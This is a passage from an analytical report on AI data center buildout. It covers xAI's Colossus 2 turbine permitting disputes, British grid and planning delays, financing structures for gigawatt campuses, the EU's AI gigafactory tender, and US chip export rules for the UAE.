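Colossus 2 stands a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border. In July 2025 an affiliate of xAI bought the Duke Energy site across the border in the suburb of Southaven. This made Mississippi's environmental agency responsible for the air permit instead of Shelby County, Tennessee, which had permitted the turbines at Colossus 1. The Mississippi agency let the company run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary.

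xAI began installing and running turbines on 1 August 2025, according to a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. The state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines on 10 March 2026, three weeks after a public hearing in Southaven at which opposition was also unanimous, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The company had 27 temporary turbines by then and later had 69. In July it agreed to remove them all by 2027 as the permanent plant came online, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*.

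The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, arguing that the temporary turbines were a major source of pollution and needed a permit before they ran. The company replied that states have the main responsibility for air quality and that the NAACP can't sue on its members' behalf. The Justice Department took the company's side in June, and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) quotes a statement that hindering work on xAI's Grok model would impair the military. Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that in October the department filed its own claim against the NAACP and asked the court to declare that the department could end the suit.

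On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's case. She found that Mississippi had relied on an exemption meant for mobile generators, which clearly didn't cover the turbines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The state agency answered that it wasn't a party to the case and that the order didn't bind it.

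In a separate legal dispute, the NAACP appealed the permanent plant's permit, arguing that the Memphis area fails federal smog standards and that Mississippi should have required the company to pay for pollution cuts nearby. The permit board held a hearing on 9 and 10 November and upheld its own decision, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

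None of this has stopped the campus from growing, and the possible penalties are small compared with the value of the time saved. At the Carnegie rate, opening the 239 MW first cluster six months early was worth roughly $840 million. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 for each day of violation. If the court counted one violation a day from August 2025 to the end of 2026, the maximum penalty would be about $64 million, less than a tenth of the gain.

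State inspectors found in July that the company had also begun work on about 30 acres in Southaven, including the site of a planned $20 billion data center, without permits to control polluted runoff. The company told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million.

### What the neighbors paid

The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so its figures come from one side of the dispute. It estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports later allegations of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides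 and 47 tons of formaldehyde. Most of the increase is probably due to the growth from 27 turbines to 69.

These are the amounts the turbines could emit at full output, and their actual emissions may have been lower. They still suggest how much the permit process can reduce pollution. xAI's application for the permanent plant put its total harmful air pollutants at just over 1,300 tons a year, less than the nitrogen oxides alone from the first 27 temporary turbines. The permanent turbines have pollution controls that the permit requires. Running temporary turbines first gave the company power sooner but exposed neighbors to dirtier air for more than a year.

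Residents also complain that a constant drone disturbs their sleep, and some have proposed a class action over it, which the companies are asking a federal court to narrow, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. xAI has said the permanent permit goes beyond what the law requires. Even with its controls, the plant could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, which would make it one of the largest fossil fuel power plants in Mississippi.

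### American resistance is growing

Opposition now reaches well beyond Memphis. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion of American data center projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large campus. That month a judge in Virginia struck down the rezoning for a 2,100-acre data center district in Prince William County because the county hadn't given proper public notice.

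Some politicians want to stop construction across whole states. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centers, but the governor vetoed it. In October, a state senator in Virginia proposed a three-year moratorium, which would matter far more because the state has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

Refusals have often moved projects without ending them. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but kept building its much larger Fairwater campus a few miles away. The Tucson developer carried on outside the city limits. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board voted against rezoning farmland for what became a Stargate campus. The developer and the landowners sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project go ahead. A small local government may not be able to afford a long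 court case against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

A statewide ban would be harder to get around than a local refusal, but a company could still build in Texas. For now, resistance probably delays many American projects by months and changes where they are built, without much reducing the total.

### Loughton and the London grid

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the British company Nscale announced an AI data center in Loughton, Essex. Microsoft would be the anchor tenant, whose long lease lets a developer borrow the money to build. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the site was to open in early 2027 with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 processors and 50 MW of power, which could later rise to 90 MW. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to processors, that many processors would need almost exactly 50 MW.

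The local grid couldn't supply even this twentieth of a gigawatt in time. By late September 2026, the expected date for full power had slipped to the 2030s (Euronews, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s*, 2026). In October, Microsoft withdrew. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said it was looking at other sources of power. Nscale remains committed to the £2 billion project, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026).

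Microsoft's decision came at an awkward time for Nscale, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts. Microsoft said the decision applied only to Loughton, and it is still Nscale's customer in Narvik, Norway, where power is available.

At the Carnegie rate, a four-year delay lowers a site's value by about a fifth, so Loughton should still have been worth having, but Microsoft left anyway. Chips meant for 2027 would be nearly due for replacement by 2031, and a customer that needs computing now can rent it elsewhere.

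### Planning consent and the connection queue

British planning decisions vary widely. Hertsmere council, north of London, approved a large data center campus at South Mimms in January 2025, about four months after the application. Northumberland's council approved the outline plan for Cambois that March, also within months. But Three Rivers council in Hertfordshire refused a 96 MW data center at Abbots Langley in January 2024, and ministers took until May 2025 to overrule it.

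Ministers can also move too fast. In 2025 they approved a 90 MW data center at Iver, west of London, over the local council's objections. Campaigners sued, and in January 2026 the government conceded that the approval was legally flawed because ministers hadn't properly secured measures to limit the data center's climate impact.

The South Mimms project got consent about four months after applying, and the refusal at Abbots Langley delayed that project by sixteen months. The grid delay at Loughton is longer, at least three years. Britain is also ten months behind the United States in the Carnegie timelines, which leave out permitting.

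The queue for grid connections explains much of the wait. Britain long handled requests in the order they arrived, so a speculative project could hold a place ahead of one that was ready to build. Requests from large electricity users grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. In February 2026 Ofgem, the energy regulator, said these requests included about 140 data center projects totaling about 50 GW, more than Britain's peak demand.

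The National Energy System Operator, which runs the British grid, reordered the queue in December 2025 to favor projects that are ready and that the country needs. That reform mainly helps power plants and batteries. Ofgem began consulting on tougher tests for large users only in February 2026, too late to help Loughton.

### Growth zones and Stargate UK

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, where data centers would get quicker planning decisions and help with grid connections. It later added cheaper electricity for zones in Scotland and parts of northern England, where wind farms often produce more than the lines can carry south. Applicants had to show that a site could have at least 500 MW of power by 2030. By January 2026 the government had named five zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

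Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced with Nscale and Nvidia in September 2025, was to use sites including Cobalt Park in the North East zone. It would start with up to 8,000 processors and could grow to 31,000. At Colossus 2's power per processor, they would need only 17 to 67 MW. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation.

| Project | Planned size | AI capacity running | Main reason |
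|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton | 50–90 MW | None | Full grid power not due until the 2030s |
| Stargate UK | about 17–67 MW | None known | OpenAI paused it |
| Cambois, in the North East zone | 720 MW | None | First opening due in 2030 |
| The five growth zones | At least 500 MW each by 2030 | No new campus of 100 MW or more known | Early stages of development |

The zones may still work, because they direct developers toward places with more room on the grid than London. But a zone named in late 2025 could hardly have a large campus running a year later, because even the fastest countries in the Carnegie model need almost two years after approval.

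### Would faster permits have been enough?

Faster planning consent alone would almost certainly not have given Britain a gigawatt campus by 2026. Cambois got its consent quickly and still won't open until 2030. OpenAI gave energy costs as one reason for pausing Stargate UK, and planning reform would not lower those. Even if the project had gone ahead in full, it would have used less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

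Permits would matter more if British developers could build their own power plants, as xAI did. DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center* describes a small-scale attempt to do this with a plant just under the size that needs Welsh government approval. A gigawatt campus would need the output of about 20 such plants. Even with permission for that much gas power, the developer would still face European gas prices and the worldwide queue for turbines.

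In the United States, lenient permitting of private gas plants clearly helped Colossus 2, but it can't explain New Carlisle and Abilene, which rely mainly on the grid. Even Colossus 2 didn't depend entirely on the exemption for temporary turbines. Mississippi approved the permanent plant eight months after xAI's affiliate bought the site. If the company had waited for that approval before building the plant, the campus might have opened about a year later, but it would probably still have reached a gigawatt before Abu Dhabi.

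## Does capital explain it?

A gigawatt campus costs about $38 billion. Few governments have budgeted that much for AI infrastructure, while the five largest American cloud companies together spend it every 20 days. But this gap doesn't explain where the campuses are built, because money crosses borders easily, and Japanese, Emirati and Canadian investors already help pay for American data centers. Customers are scarcer than capital. Lenders want a financially strong company to sign a long lease before they finance a campus, and nearly all the companies that could fill a gigawatt are American.

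### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the typical cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, labor, and electrical and cooling equipment. Its current estimates for individual sites are lower, and those for Abilene, Shackelford County and Abu Dhabi all work out to about $37.9 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI probably applied one standard cost to all three, so the figures can't show whether it is cheaper to build in Abu Dhabi than in Texas.

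Other estimates range from $35 billion, by the research firm Bernstein, to $50–60 billion, by Nvidia. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein thinks Nvidia's estimate is based on future, more expensive generations of chips.

Epoch AI's latest cost model converts the upfront cost into a yearly one, much as a bank works out the payments on a loan:

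annual capital cost = upfront cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. The formula gives a yearly capital cost equal to 24% of the upfront cost for servers and networks, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. With running costs, the total for a gigawatt is $8.5 billion a year. If the $37.9 billion figure divides between hardware and everything else as the $44 billion did, capital costs $7.8 billion a year and electricity adds about $0.6 billion, which is almost the same total.

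The lifespan of the chips affects the campus's annual cost far more than the electricity bill does. The campus would cost about $13 billion a year if the chips lasted three years, and about $7 billion if they lasted seven.

### Company spending and public budgets

FactSet (2026) expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $690 billion on capital projects in fiscal 2026. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 AI spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026), an increase that would pay for six gigawatt campuses.

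The table compares some of this spending with public programmes elsewhere. The last column divides each sum by $37.9 billion.

| Spender | Amount | Period | Gigawatts it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American cloud companies | over $690 billion | Fiscal 2026 | 18 |
| Alphabet alone | $180–190 billion | 2026 | about 5 |
| Japan, chips and AI together | ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) | To fiscal 2030 | 1.7 |
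| EU gigafactories, public share | €10 billion (about $11 billion), mostly not guaranteed | From 2026 | 0.3 |
| South Korea, AI research and development | $7 billion | To 2027 | 0.2 |
| Britain, public computing | up to £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) | To 2030 | 0.07 |
| Canada, AI computing | C$2 billion (about $1.4 billion) | Five years from 2024 | 0.04 |

Alphabet's figure comes from Fortune (2026) and South Korea's from Latitude Media. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and several programmes pay for other things. Much of Japan's money, for example, is for making semiconductors.

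Small public budgets alone are also a weak explanation. Private companies paid for the three American campuses that have passed a gigawatt, so a government elsewhere would need to pay for a campus only if those companies and their lenders refused to fund it.

The companies are starting to run short of cash. Their capital spending is growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. In June, Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, though not until 2028 at Microsoft. Oracle's spending already far exceeded its cash flow, leaving it with free cash flow of minus $23.69 billion in fiscal 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). More of the money for new campuses therefore has to come from outside investors, who can choose among countries.

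### Who paid for Abilene

Four groups of companies share the cost and risk of the original Abilene campus. According to Converge Digest, Crusoe develops the buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with the New York investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data center investor Primary Digital Infrastructure. JPMorgan reportedly lent more than $9 billion of that sum.

| Party | Contribution | Return |
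|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Roughly $5 billion of their own money | Ownership of the buildings, and the rent left after loan payments |
| JPMorgan | Construction loans of over $9 billion | Interest, with a claim on the property if payments stop |
| Oracle | The chips, and a lease reported to run for 15 years | Payments from OpenAI |
| OpenAI | A long contract for computing | Use of the chips |

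The venture's $15 billion seems high given Epoch AI's estimate that the whole campus, including chips, would cost $31.2 billion. On Epoch AI's typical split, everything except IT hardware would cost about $10 billion. Bernstein attributes a larger share of the cost to physical infrastructure, which would raise that figure to $13 billion. The venture's $15 billion may also cover interest during construction, the gas plant or a reserve for overruns.

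OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the joint venture, and the venture uses that rent to repay its loans. The lenders therefore depend mainly on Oracle, a long-established company, rather than on OpenAI, which was still losing money when they made the loans.

Oracle takes a large risk. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its terms for Abilene, but its later contract with Oracle, for 4.5 GW at other sites, is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, above the $8.5 billion cost that Epoch AI calculates. But if OpenAI left Abilene after five years, Oracle would still owe ten years of rent on the buildings, and the chips in them would be old.

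### Why lenders want a tenant first

An idle campus costs nearly as much as a busy one. Switching everything off would save the owner little more than the electricity bill, which is about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost. A developer who built only the shell, without chips, would still face capital costs of $1.5–1.8 billion a year. Few lenders will accept that risk unless an anchor tenant has already promised to pay.

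Anthropic's recent borrowing shows how much money a company can raise on a promise. In November 2025 the company announced a $50 billion programme of American data centers, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces two parts of the debt behind the programme, which total nearly $50 billion.

The first part pays for chips. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the investors. The chipmaker Broadcom, which profits from the sale, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and then covers any remaining debt that it guaranteed, up to a reported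 $29 billion.

The second part pays for buildings. Before construction began, five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and use them to supply computing capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay. Even with that backing, the $3.2 billion loan for Lake Mariner, one of the five projects, carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because a late building would delay the rent.

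The chip deal shows roughly how much a strong guarantor lowers borrowing costs. The largest group of investors with Broadcom's guarantee accepted 5.75% interest. Those without it wanted 8.5%, partly because they are also last in line for repayment. On a gigawatt costing $37.9 billion, the extra 2.75 percentage points would add about $1 billion a year if the owner borrowed the full amount. Electricity at American prices costs $0.6 billion a year. For a developer choosing a country, a creditworthy customer may therefore be worth more than cheap power.

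Few companies can give lenders that kind of assurance for a gigawatt. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent on a similar scale, though Anthropic needed help from larger companies to borrow. Chinese companies such as ByteDance also rent data centers abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. No European, Japanese, Korean or Canadian company is known to have leased close to a gigawatt for AI at a single site.

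### Foreign money in American campuses

Investors in rich countries without gigawatt campuses have been among the most eager backers of American ones, which suggests that a shortage of capital isn't what keeps the campuses out of those countries. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, took financial responsibility for the Stargate programme when it began in January 2025, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became Stargate's chairman. A SoftBank subsidiary is developing a Stargate site in Milam County, Texas. In Japan, SoftBank's planned AI data center in Hokkaido would start at 50 MW.

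MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor, is a major backer of Stargate and has invested in a French campus. In October 2025 it joined BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft in a $40 billion agreement to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American developer. Latitude Media reports that ADQ, another Abu Dhabi state investor, formed a $25 billion partnership to build power plants for data centers, mostly in the United States. Abu Dhabi is also building its own gigawatt phase, so investing abroad doesn't prevent a country from building at home.

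Foreign pension and sovereign funds also help pay for American data centers. In 2024 Canada's largest pension fund, CPP Investments, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, joined the American company Equinix in a venture of more than $15 billion to build over 1.5 GW of data centers in the United States. Norway's sovereign fund holds about $2 trillion, enough to pay for around 50 one-gigawatt campuses, but it can invest only outside Norway. It helps pay for American campuses through its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Norway's own largest AI site, in Narvik, should reach 230 MW.

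The argument that money is the main constraint has some support. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck in the AI build-out when it introduced a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that depend heavily on outside lenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost $50 billion, and the consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, which would take about $7 trillion to meet. A shortage of capital could slow construction worldwide, but it wouldn't explain why investors from Tokyo and Toronto fund projects in Texas.

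### The EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union has tried both to raise the money and to provide a customer. In February 2025 its executive, the European Commission, promised €20 billion for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for training advanced models in Europe. Companies responded that June with non-binding proposals to buy at least three million of the latest GPUs in total, according to BeBeez. Officials planned a formal call for bids in the last quarter of 2025.

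The call opened on 30 July 2026, nearly 18 months after the promise. Khazna took about as long to build its first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European plan had by then grown to seven sites and €30 billion, with €20 billion to come from private investors.

The sites are far smaller than the name suggests. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, sets minimum sizes in H100-equivalents in its *Tender Specifications* (2026). In the table, these are converted to power on the assumption that one Nvidia GB200 processor equals 2.5 H100s and uses as much power as one in the first cluster at Colossus 2.

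| | Medium sites (four planned) | Large sites (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, minimum H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Full size, minimum H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Full size in IT power, approximate | 65 MW | 87 MW |
| EU money for first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

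All seven sites at their minimum full size would need about 520 MW, less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. Their first phases together would need about 190 MW, slightly less than the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. Bidders may build larger sites, but they wouldn't get more EU money. According to the tender, each gigafactory would cost an estimated €4–5 billion or more, which would buy 120 to 150 MW at Epoch AI's price. At that size, all seven together would roughly equal a single gigawatt campus.

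### Money, rules or customers

Public money for the EU's AI gigafactories has been slow to arrive. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only €1 billion of EU funding is firm and another €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget. Participating countries must at least match the EU's share. EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that on 5 November the organizers moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some countries hadn't finished their budgets. The deadline for the large sites stayed at 3 December.

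The original deadline for both lots was 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was extending it after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large contracts often file at the last moment. In November, Nokia, Nscale and three other companies announced that they would bid to build linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

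The rules add work for bidders. A company under European control must lead each project, and core operations and data must stay in the EU under European law. Bidders also need a plan to run European-controlled software within four years of opening, and a public body must approve major ownership changes. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) quotes Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce, who names bureaucracy as German investors' main worry. When the organizers gave the medium sites until February, they also discarded every bid and draft in their system, for both sizes of site, and told companies to resubmit them.

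Rules can put off bidders altogether. In South Korea, two calls in 2025 for a national AI computing center drew no bids. The government then dropped its demand for majority public ownership, and a group led by Samsung SDS applied.

However, European rules allow American hyperscalers to rent capacity in a gigafactory and run their own services there without meeting most of the sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen their users. Open Future infers that European demand alone may not be enough at first to make the sites profitable.

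Public commitments to Europe's planned sites are too small to replace a customer like Oracle, whose lease in Abilene covers the whole campus. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking describes public authorities as a "strategic anchor customer" that will buy computing time once the sites open. For a medium site, the firm commitment is €100 million from the EU and at least as much from national governments. The minimum total of €200 million is 4–5% of the cost of the finished site, or roughly an eighth of the cost of a first phase a third as large.

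Later payments would help, but the EU will pay no more than 17% of the computing equipment's cost. If equipment makes up 70% of a €5 billion site, the EU would pay at most about €600 million. If national governments matched that, public purchases would cover about a quarter of the site's cost. Private investors would still have to find customers for the rest and pay for construction before any public money arrived.

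Budgets and rules explain most of the delay in the EU's programme, but its modest size probably has more to do with customers. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's programme, more than the EU hopes to raise for all seven sites, because one company had promised to pay for the computing and two larger companies backed it.

### A customer willing to commit to a place

Sines, on the Portuguese coast, is the best test of whether power is enough without a large customer. Latitude Media reported in April 2025 that the developer Start Campus had secured 1.2 GW of power there, about as much as the original Abilene campus uses. Yet the largest AI site due to be running in the EU by the end of 2026 is Béthune in France, at 120 MW. AI computing at Sines must therefore use less than a tenth of the secured power. Portugal is now seeking one of the EU's AI gigafactories for the site, with up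 to €200 million of public money for computing time.

Loughton, by contrast, lost Microsoft when its grid connection slipped to the 2030s. Microsoft then rented more capacity in Narvik, which had power. Customers with money to spend will go abroad, but they commit to a site only when it has a believable date for power. American sites have usually offered more power sooner.

A government could itself be the anchor tenant. At Epoch AI's annual cost figure, renting a full gigawatt for five years would commit it to about $43 billion, more than the EU hopes to raise from public and private sources combined.

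## Does state backing explain it?

State backing explains much of Abu Dhabi's progress but little of the American lead. The three campuses that have passed a gigawatt got most of their public support from states and towns, and little from Washington. The federal government has more influence through its control over which countries can buy advanced AI chips. The UAE negotiated for over a year to get them, and China can't obtain enough despite its ample power and land. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India can currently import them without an American license, so export rules do little to explain why those countries lack gigawatt-scale campuses.

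### Six kinds of support

| Support | United States | UAE | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Offers a few federal sites | Set aside 26 square kilometers | Local authorities clear villages | Names growth zones |
| Power plants and lines | Leaves them mostly to utilities and developers | State companies build ahead of demand | State companies build most of them | Reorders the grid queue |
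| Taxes and prices | States and towns waive taxes | Low general tax rates | Some provinces subsidize electricity | Cheaper power in some zones |
| Permits | Shorter federal reviews, but states issue most permits | Backs the project from the top | Steers projects to chosen inland hubs | Ministers can overrule councils |
| Computing time | Buys little compared with private customers | Government agencies are likely customers | Local governments and state companies buy and build | Up to £2 billion by 2030 |
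| Advanced chips | Controls exports | Won access in a deal with Washington | Washington restricts the best ones, and Beijing discourages Nvidia's | Needs no license at present |

A government can, on its own authority, provide everything a campus needs except the chips. A rich country can manage the cost. In the Carnegie model, tax incentives from US states are worth about as much as opening a campus six months sooner.

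The UAE's advantage is coordination. Companies close to the state control both the campus and its power supply, and few outsiders can block the project. In Britain, private companies own the transmission lines and councils decide most planning applications. Ministers can name a growth zone, but they can't simply order someone to build a gigawatt of supply there.

### Federal measures in the United States

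In an executive order of 23 July 2025, President Trump directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 MW and to find federal land for them. These reviews apply only when a project needs federal land, money or permits, so the order does little for a campus on private land.

That month, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina for private developers. By December 2026, no campus on federal land had reached a gigawatt. Developers had started work on all three gigawatt campuses before Trump signed the order.

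The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most transmission between states, could have more influence on future campuses. Troutman Energy Report traces FERC's current work to October 2025, when the Energy Secretary directed it to consider new rules for connecting large loads. That December, FERC told the grid operator PJM to write clear rules for data centers next to power plants. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* explains that the rules must include a service without guaranteed supply, for customers that can cope with interruptions.

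FERC went further on 18 June 2026 and opened proceedings that require each regional grid operator under its authority to defend its rules for large loads or change them, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). The six operators had until 17 August to respond on five categories of reform, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that FERC did not impose a single national tariff. Dealing with each operator separately reduces the risk of lawsuits, but developers will still face different terms in each region.

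Disputes continued after the deadline. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) reported that Microsoft was contesting the terms for its planned data centers in Wisconsin. In Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the utility ComEd of using its monopoly to block a project. The orders also don't cover ERCOT, so they don't help Abilene.

The most direct federal help to a gigawatt campus has come in court, where the Justice Department sided with xAI in a dispute over the turbines that power Colossus 2. That may have protected the campus from a shutdown, but the turbines were already running when the department stepped in.

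### Why chips need Washington's permission

American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips. Taiwanese factories make most of them, but US export rules also cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing of AI chip exports to the whole world. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada, would have faced few limits. Most other countries, including India and the UAE, would each have had a default cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. That equals about 20,000 of Nvidia's current chips, which need roughly 43 MW.

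BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. On 14 July 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to write one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The worldwide license requirement is still in the regulations. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforces it only for certain groups of countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, and for companies with a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The UAE has its own rules. BIS doesn't enforce the requirement for Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada or India, so a company there can order as many Nvidia processors as it can pay for, unless its parent is in one of the embargoed countries. This depends on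 enforcement guidance, which a later administration could quickly withdraw.

### How many chips the UAE got

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for chip exports alongside the Abu Dhabi campus. A draft would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). A fifth would have gone to G42 and most of the rest to American companies operating in the country.

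The US then issued export licenses slowly. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported in October that the first batch included none for G42 and that the pace frustrated some Emirati officials. The table converts the published numbers to IT power using Colossus 2's ratio, except for the older chips in the first row.

| Step | Chips | Approximate IT power |
|---|---|---|
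| Microsoft's shipments under Biden-era licenses | 21,500 A100-equivalents | At most 20 MW |
| Planned quota, May 2025 | 500,000 a year | 1,090 MW a year |
| New license for Microsoft, September 2025 | 60,400 A100-equivalents, or roughly 7,600 GB300s | 17 MW |
| Approval for G42, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 76 MW |
| Deployment by Aleria, August 2026 | 16,000 Nvidia chips | 35 MW |

The Microsoft figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPUs on their way to the UAE* and The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. The A100 dates from 2020, so counting in A100s makes a small shipment of newer chips look large. The source for G42's approval is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

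The planned chip quota was large enough to fill a gigawatt campus every year. But the approval G42 received in November 2025 covered only about 38% of the chips that would fit in the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi.

Figures for actual deliveries are scarcer. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) covers an expansion by Aleria, an Abu Dhabi AI company, but that expansion also includes a new data center in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may be there.

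A new rule removed most of these limits on 10 July 2026. The UAE government, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, which leaves out Emirati state-owned corporations. The investor MGX still needs licenses, but BIS intends to review its applications favorably.

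G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then or successfully apply to keep it. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS hasn't defined what becoming a US company means. The remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE is unlikely to be ready before 2028, so G42 may need new permission for most of the chips on its own campus. OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no expiry date, and both companies could import chips for the same buildings.

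### What the UAE gave in return

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to The Straits Times. It also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but did not break the sum down by project.

In July 2026 the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). If that means a dollar abroad for every dollar at home, the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would commit the country to spending about another $38 billion in the United States. Few middle powers could afford to spend that much abroad as a condition of building a campus at home.

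The UAE's military help also played a part. The Commerce Department cited the country's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American-Israeli strikes on Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the new chip rule as a reward for it. G42 instead credits years of work with several American administrations. The military help and the earlier work probably both mattered, since the framework predates the war but the broadest access came after it.

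The UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same approval as G42 in November 2025, for up to 35,000 chips. Those chips would account for less than a tenth of Humain's gigawatt target, and it still needs a license for each further batch.

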